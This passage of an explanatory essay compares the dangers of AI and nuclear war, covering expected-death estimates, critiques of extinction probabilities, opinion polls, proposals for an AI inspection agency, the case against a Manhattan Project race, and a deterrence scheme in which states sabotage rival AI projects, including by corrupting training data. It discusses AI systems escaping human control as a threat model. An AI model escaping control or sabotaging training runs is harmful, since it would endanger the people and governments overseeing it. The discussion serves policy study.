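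Carlsmith estimated the chance of yet another event, a loss of human power by 2070, at about 5 per cent and later at more than 10. None of these personal estimates is paired with an estimate for nuclear war over the same period, so they can't show by themselves which danger is greater.

### How one assumption can reverse the ranking

Expected deaths give one way to put both dangers on the same scale. Suppose that over the next twenty years there is a 1 per cent chance of an all-out war between the United States and Russia and a 0.4 per cent chance that AI kills everyone. These numbers are only for illustration. With a world population of 8 billion, AI causes

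0.004 × 8 billion = 32 million

expected deaths. If the war kills 360 million people in the attacks and causes no global famine, it causes

0.01 × 360 million = 3.6 million

expected deaths, so AI is about nine times worse. But if smoke from the burning cities blocks enough sunlight to starve another 5 billion people, the figure is

0.01 × 5.36 billion ≈ 54 million

and nuclear war is worse. Neither the chance of war nor anything about AI has changed. The ranking depends entirely on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, which climate scientists still dispute.

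This ranking can easily change. If the chance of extinction from AI is 1 per cent instead of 0.4, AI causes 80 million expected deaths and is again the greater danger. The estimates above differ by far more than the gap between 0.4 and 1 per cent.

Expected deaths also leave out the loss of future generations, which matters to many people. More than a billion people would probably survive even the largest nuclear war and could have descendants, while extinction would leave no survivors. Anyone who gives great weight to future generations will therefore fear extinction much more than these figures suggest. Nuclear war may worry people more if they mainly want to prevent deaths in this century, especially because it could happen with existing technology.

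### Whether governments should use these numbers

Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that percentage predictions of doom are "absolutely unscientific". In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a trustworthy probability must come from either similar past cases or an established theory. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of a crash from the records of millions of similar drivers. An astronomer can use an asteroid's orbit and the law of gravity to estimate its chance of hitting the Earth. They argue that extinction by AI has neither basis, so any number is only somebody's opinion.

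They don't think good forecasters can solve the problem. A forecaster earns a reputation on questions like who will win an election, where the chances are fairly even and the answer soon arrives. Nobody can check in the same way whether a forecaster is good at estimating very small chances. Suppose someone gives each of a hundred unrelated disasters a 1 per cent chance, and none of them happens. This proves little, because there was a 37 per cent chance of no disasters if every estimate was right, and the right estimate could also have been 0.1 per cent.

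A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts supports Narayanan and Kapoor. One group estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median answer was 5 per cent. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control AI, and their median answer was 10 per cent, even though a disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than the same disaster from any cause. Many of the researchers had probably never worked out a number before and were influenced by the wording.

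Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They think a government that restricts what people may do owes those people reasons they could be expected to accept, and that a guess expressed as a percentage isn't such a reason. They prefer policies that would help whether the risk is large or small, such as better defences against cyberattacks.

Their argument applies to nuclear war too, though less strongly. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. But if the risk had been 3.6 per cent every year, there would still have been a 5 per cent chance of 81 years without nuclear war. The record can therefore rule out only very high risks, and can't show whether the chance is 1 per cent a year or 0.01 per cent. Nuclear experts have evidence that AI researchers lack, including accounts of false alarms and of crises in which leaders came close to war.

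*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it in cold weather. The engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either, but NASA still had to choose between launching and waiting. The paper argues that when people can't avoid choosing, they have to use rough and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing also has risks. Like Howard, the paper considers the worry that a big enough imagined disaster could outweigh everything else. It replies that the probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny.

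A government's choice can even reveal roughly what probability it must have in mind. Suppose it could slow AI development in a way that would halve the chance of extinction, but the delay to new medicines would cost a million lives. Slowing down saves more lives than it costs, on average, if

*p* × 0.5 × 8 billion > 1 million

which means that *p* is above 0.025 per cent, or one in 4,000. A government that only wanted to save lives and refused to slow down would be acting as if the risk were below that. It might never mention a probability, but its decision would make sense only if the risk were small enough.

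Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the figures in this example are no more reliable than the probability. Nobody knows whether a delay would halve the risk or only give a more reckless company the lead. They are right that a government shouldn't treat 5 per cent as a measurement, as it can a crash rate, but a government doesn't always need an exact figure. Even the sceptics' estimate in the 2024 study, about 0.1 per cent, was above the one-in-4,000 threshold, so a government could support that delay without deciding whose estimate was best. If the delay caused 100 million deaths instead, the threshold would be 2.5 per cent. The estimate from the tournament's superforecasters would then be well below the threshold, Hubinger's well above it, and the tournament AI experts' 3 per cent just above it.

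## What the comparison does to public opinion and policy

People more often hear that AI is like the atomic bomb, or worse, than work out the expected deaths from each. The comparison may affect what they fear and what they want a government to do. Officials and executives have used it to argue for international inspectors and for a crash programme to build advanced AI before China does.

### The metaphors people choose

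Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like …". They collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most of them into 20 kinds, none of which was a weapon. About 10 per cent of the answers compared AI to a tool such as a calculator, another 10 per cent to a brain, 9 per cent to a search engine, and 8 per cent to a robot, including the Terminator. Only 1 per cent compared it to a god, and 0.5 per cent, or 57 people, to a thief.

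The researchers asked for the best metaphor for how AI *works*, and even someone terrified of AI would be unlikely to say that it works like a warhead. The answers are therefore weak evidence about whether people think AI is as dangerous as a bomb, but better evidence about whether they see it as a tool or as something that acts. Over the period, people became less likely to compare AI to a computer or search engine and more likely to compare it to a teacher, friend or assistant, and the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 per cent.

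Cheng and colleagues also tested how well the metaphors predicted trust in AI. People's age, gender, ethnicity, use of AI and survey date explained 12 per cent of the variation in trust. The kind of metaphor explained another 3 per cent, and scores for how warm, competent and human-like each metaphor sounded explained 6 more, for a total of 21 per cent. "Thief" was associated with low trust and "God" with high trust, so people who picture AI as immensely powerful aren't necessarily afraid of it. As Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, the survey can't show that metaphors cause trust. A person may call AI a thief because they already distrust it.

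Metaphors may change opinions on other subjects. In one line of research, people who read about crime as a "virus" infecting a city were more likely to favour rehabilitation over punishment than people who read about it as a "beast". But a Dutch team later ran similar experiments and found no such effect.

### What happens when researchers change the wording

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI as though it were a person changes readers' opinions of it. They gave Americans seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. The models "think" and "make decisions" in one version and "exhibit patterns" in the other. Among the 718 people who read these pages, the human-like wording had little or no effect on nearly every opinion the researchers measured, including fear of losing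 control to AI. People who argue over whether to call AI a tool may therefore overestimate how much the word affects opinion, at least after a single reading.

A fifth group of 97 people read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. One passage warned that AI's capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Afterward, the group viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and was less confident that testing could make AI safe.

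The researchers reported the strength of this evidence as a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a change in opinion with how well they fit no change. The factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. Both are strong evidence that opinion changed, but they don't show how much. The results on losing control were inconclusive.

People answered different questions about testing before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order, so the questions themselves could explain part of that change. The result on society is more reliable because people answered the same question both times. The readers also described a chatbot in more human-like terms afterwards, so talk of catastrophe may push people towards seeing AI as an agent.

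Hou and colleagues included the nuclear comparison as one passage among several pages of warnings and weren't trying to test it. No published experiment appears to isolate its effect. A good one would give everyone the same article except for one sentence, which would say AI was as powerful as nuclear weapons for one group and as powerful as electricity for another. It would then ask about inspecting AI companies and about racing China, since the comparison might increase support for both. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in support from 50 to 55 per cent, researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group, sixteen times as many as read the frightening articles.

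*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of seven countries, found more support for regulation among people who saw AI as a high risk and among those who knew more about it. Political ideology and trust in government made no clear difference. The nuclear comparison could therefore increase support for regulation if it frightens people, but nobody has shown that it has this effect.

### Where the public ranks the two dangers

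Ordinary people mostly worry more about nuclear weapons than about AI. In August 2025 the polling company YouGov asked 1,128 American adults to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. 55 per cent chose nuclear war, 34 per cent climate change and 26 per cent a pandemic. When YouGov put a similar question to Britons in 2023, 55 per cent chose nuclear war and 17 per cent chose AI, up from 7 per cent for AI in February 2022.

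How a pollster asks the question also affects the answers. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people to name three causes of human extinction without showing them a list. It estimated that 42 per cent of British adults would name nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, and 9 per cent would name AI, about the same as natural disasters. Some people seem to worry about AI only when a pollster mentions it.

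The forecasters in the 2022 tournament ranked AI above nuclear weapons as an extinction risk, but not as a cause of a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity. The public, which ranks nuclear weapons higher, may be thinking of that second kind of disaster, or of the weapon that has already destroyed two cities. Risk experts expect AI to move up their own rankings. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks harm from AI 30th over the next two years and fifth over the next ten, the largest rise of any risk.

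In a July 2026 poll of 1,559 American adults (YouGov, 2026), 63 per cent said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent said too slowly. People can want AI to slow down without thinking it is worse than the atomic bomb, so a politician who wants to regulate AI may not need the nuclear comparison.

### An inspection agency for AI

The best-known proposal based on nuclear history is an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has suggested one, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), and Sam Altman has suggested a national regulator like the one that oversees American nuclear power stations. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* reports that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has also cited the IAEA as an example.

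Much of the IAEA's work is accounting. A government declares how much nuclear material it has, and inspectors check the records against what they measure:

missing = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships out 80. It should have 520 left. If inspectors find 519, one kilogram is missing. This gap could be a measuring error, but a gap of 10 kilograms would be alarming because the IAEA uses 8 kilograms as the rough amount someone would need for a bomb.

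Inspectors could count AI chips in much the same way, because chips are physical objects and very few companies can make the best ones. The method fails for a trained model, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. The formula then gives zero, and the inspectors find nothing wrong. Counting the chips in a data centre also doesn't show what they are computing.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons in nuclear history, many of which discuss these problems. One argues that inspecting AI could become about as manageable as inspecting nuclear weapons if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods early. Another warns that chips are harder to find than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and that controls on chips become much less effective once a developer has released a model's weights. A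 third draws on the 1987 treaty that banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. It argues that engineers should make permitted AI systems easier to tell apart from forbidden ones, because inspectors can't enforce a limit if they can't tell which systems violate it.

The IAEA also can't force countries to obey. North Korea expelled its inspectors at the end of 2002, announced days later that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and exploded its first bomb in 2006. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British research institute, argued in 2023 that the nuclear model would not work for AI.

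An agency would also need governments to agree on what they were giving up. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve America's lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, was more successful. One work in Hatz's review attributes this to timing, because by then the superpowers could destroy each other and both gained by stopping other countries from getting the bomb. The United States and China have no such shared understanding about AI.

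The treaty also offered help with nuclear power to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. A proposal called "Chips for Peace" would copy this bargain. Countries that regulated their most advanced AI would share its benefits, and other countries would find it harder to buy chips.

An AI inspection agency could usefully check who was training the largest models, and perhaps whether they were keeping to agreed limits. But it couldn't recall a model that people had already downloaded, or find every customer who had turned an existing model into an agent that runs unattended.

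### A Manhattan Project for AI

Other people look at the same history and want to repeat the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) gives two American examples. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to get advanced AI before anyone else. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

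The Manhattan Project depended on conditions that no longer exist. The government was the only customer for an atomic bomb, and the army could keep the scientists at a fenced site in New Mexico. Today, private companies employ most leading AI researchers, own most of the chips, and sell what they make to the public.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) opposes a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, though it draws heavily on nuclear history itself. Dan Hendrycks heads the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran a company that supplied training data before he joined Meta. They imagine the government moving chips and researchers to a desert compound to build a superintelligence. The paper argues that satellites could easily see the compound, many of the best researchers would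 be Chinese citizens, and China would have every reason to attack or sabotage the project before it finished.

Secrecy didn't protect the atomic bomb's design for long. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of it to the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Toby Ord compared the risks of AI and nuclear war in *The Precipice*. Hatz reports that he concluded from such leaks that an AI developer that postponed safety work until it was about to build a very powerful system would probably have rivals close behind and little time left to do the work.

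The argument for racing usually runs like this:

1. The first country to build superintelligence will dominate the others.
2. A rival country is trying to build it.
3. So our country should build it first.

The conclusion follows only if the winner can also control what it has built. That was a reasonable assumption about the bomb, because the army could lock a finished bomb in a bunker and expect it to stay there. Someone who applies the argument to superintelligence is treating AI as a tool, even if they describe it as frightening.

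An invented example shows how much this matters. Two governments are trying to build a superintelligence. Each scores 100 if it ends up controlling the system and 0 if its rival does, and both lose points if nobody controls it. Racing makes a government more likely to finish first but leaves less time for safety. The last two columns give one government's average score, each for a different number of points lost if nobody is in control.

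| Our government | Rival | Chance that nobody controls it | Our chance of winning if somebody does | Score if losing control costs 100 | Score if losing control costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes slowly | Goes slowly | 5% | 50% | 42.5 | −2.5 |
| Races | Goes slowly | 12% | 90% | 67.2 | −40.8 |
| Goes slowly | Races | 12% | 10% | −3.2 | −111.2 |
| Races | Races | 20% | 50% | 20 | −160 |

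The first score, for example, is 0.95 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 42.5.

If the penalty for losing control is 100 points, our government does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and score 20, when each could have scored 42.5. If the penalty is 1,000 points, our government does better by going slowly, even if its rival races. A politician who thinks of AI as a bomb sets the third column to zero, which removes the downside of racing from the calculation.

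The comparison could keep both governments out of a race only if they saw the danger in the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials might accept a more than 10 per cent risk of losing control because they thought defeat by a rival was just as bad. During the Cold War, some Americans said "better dead than Red", the kind of all-or-nothing thinking that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warned about.

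American politicians already use the AI race with China as a reason to regulate less. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The paper argues that this reasoning also weakens international agreements, leaving them as statements of principle that nobody has to follow. Testing a model before the army uses it makes the army less likely to buy something it can't control, though some regulation may slow companies down.

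A race can also continue after the reason for it has gone. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany had no serious bomb programme. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos for that reason, but nearly everyone else stayed. An AI project with thousands of staff and hundreds of billions of dollars in funding would probably be no easier to stop if its rival turned out to be far behind.

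### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues would rather discourage a race by threatening any state that tries to win it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower could destroy the other without being destroyed in return. A state that builds a superintelligence could use it to dominate its rivals, or could lose control of it and endanger everybody. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project either way, and a state that expects sabotage has much less to gain by trying.

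This argument doesn't depend on whether AI is a tool or an agent, which is an advantage over the argument for racing. It also avoids the problem of how to threaten a machine, because it is aimed at governments, which have cities and power stations to lose.

A government would first spy on the rival's AI project. It might then secretly corrupt the training data so that the finished model performed poorly. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers that control the data centre's cooling or power, and as a last resort it could fire missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They also want governments to make these steps clear to one another in advance, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a centre that only runs chatbots.

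Governments would find it harder to use this threat than the nuclear one. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see. Sabotage has to come *before* the superintelligence exists, when spies may not be able to tell which projects are dangerous. Suppose a government watches 50 large training projects in a year, and one of them is a real attempt to dominate the world. Its spies recognize a dangerous project 90 per cent of the time and mistake a harmless one for a dangerous one 5 per cent of the time. On average they will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 49 × 0.05 = 2.45 false ones. The chance that any particular alarm is correct is

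0.9 / (0.9 + 2.45) ≈ 0.27

or 27 per cent. If the government sabotaged every suspicious project, nearly three-quarters of its attacks would hit harmless ones. If inspections cut the rate of false alarms from 5 per cent to 0.5, the chance that an alarm was correct would rise to 79 per cent. Deterrence by sabotage therefore works much better alongside some kind of inspection agency, which would need the trust that threats of sabotage tend to destroy.

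The historical record is mixed as well. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Stuxnet, a computer program that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, later wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. An AI company could recover even faster from some attacks if it kept spare copies of its model.

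Sabotage might still gain time, which could be valuable if governments used it to negotiate. But a missile strike on a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start the kind of war that deterrence is meant to prevent. Governments would be wise to agree on inspections before they rely on threats.

### Learning from the differences

Many critics think the nuclear comparison does more harm than good. AI Frontiers calls it conceptually flawed as a basis for policy, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology, used for everything from homework to warfare. This is a good reason not to regulate every AI product as strictly as plutonium, but a weaker objection to rules for the few companies that can train the largest models, since a government can regulate those companies without regulating everyday uses of AI.

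Gibbons argues that the comparison is misdirecting AI policy, and she wants the American government to have more time to deal with the dangers. She thinks three parts of the comparison need closer examination: command, safety and the Manhattan Project. She finds it useful on command because it draws attention to how much power a few individuals have. Most Americans are uncomfortable that the president alone can order a nuclear strike, and some members of Congress want to limit the president's power to order a first strike. The head of an AI company can likewise decide to release a model that may eventually help people harm millions of others.

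But a released model does its damage later, when somebody misuses it. A *Foreign Affairs* article on the trouble with the nuclear analogy, cited by Gibbons, argues that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to releasing a powerful technology that anyone can use and improve. This point is strongest for models whose weights are public, because a developer can still switch off a model that runs only on its own computers.

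AI regulators may learn more about safety from nuclear power stations than from nuclear weapons. Some of the works Hatz reviews examine how governments regulate reactors. Before running a plant, an operator has to show that certain risks are below a set limit, so the regulator doesn't have to prove that the plant is dangerous. Other works examine how nuclear laws decide who pays after an accident, and how power stations report near misses. Governments could apply all three ideas to AI without assuming that it is a weapon. Developers would struggle to meet the first requirement at present, because nobody knows how to calculate the chance that a very capable system will escape control. This difficulty is also an argument for the requirement, because developers would have to do the research before building such a system.

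Hatz replies to the critics that people can learn from an analogy even when the two things are very different. She finds that researchers use nuclear history in three ways that don't depend on a close resemblance:

- It provides concepts, such as deterrence, for describing how rivals behave.
- It shows what to avoid, as the failure of the Baruch Plan does.
- It makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered giving up control of atomic energy.

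The accounting formula shows how a difference between nuclear material and AI can guide policy. It works for plutonium but fails for copied files, and the reason it fails shows why governments should track chips and guard model weights. Researchers have also adapted nuclear theories to AI. One study in Hatz's review combines a nuclear arms race with a race between companies for a patent. It found that spending more on safety can sometimes increase the danger, because developers then feel confident enough to release less mature systems sooner.

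Hatz is right about careful research, but her review is a less reliable judgment of the comparison in general. She included only works that drew lessons for AI from nuclear history, and left out those that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case in enough depth. Many of the comparison's harshest critics write short opinion pieces, which a search like hers would tend to miss. She also doesn't describe how politicians use the comparison. A senator who says that America must win an AI arms race probably hasn't studied the Baruch Plan closely. The researchers in her review mostly reject the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole, though some use it for military AI.

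### Whether warnings of doom serve the companies

Some people suspect that AI companies compare their products with nuclear weapons because it is good for business. In their view, the warnings are advertising, since investors may think that anything powerful enough to end the world must also be worth a great deal of money, or they are a way for big companies to shape the law. For example, a licence that costs ten million dollars to obtain would be a minor expense for OpenAI but would put a small competitor out of business.

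The companies have given people reasons to be suspicious. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models. A month later, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI law. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect AI companies from differing state laws, partly because of competition with China.

However, a warning can be true even if a company profits from it, as when a smoke alarm maker warns about fires. Many people who issue such warnings about AI have nothing to sell. In 1960, when there was barely an AI industry, Wiener warned about losing control of machines. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

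The experiment by Hou and colleagues also gives some reason to doubt that predictions of doom are good advertising for AI, at least to the public. People who read the frightening articles thought worse of AI and trusted safety tests less. Investors may react differently, but the experiment did not test investment decisions.

AI companies' warnings may be self-interested, and that should affect who writes the rules. A government can take a company's warning seriously without letting the company decide which tests it must pass or how much a licence costs. The government should be at least as suspicious of the claim that America has to win an AI race, which can bring AI companies both public money and fewer restrictions.
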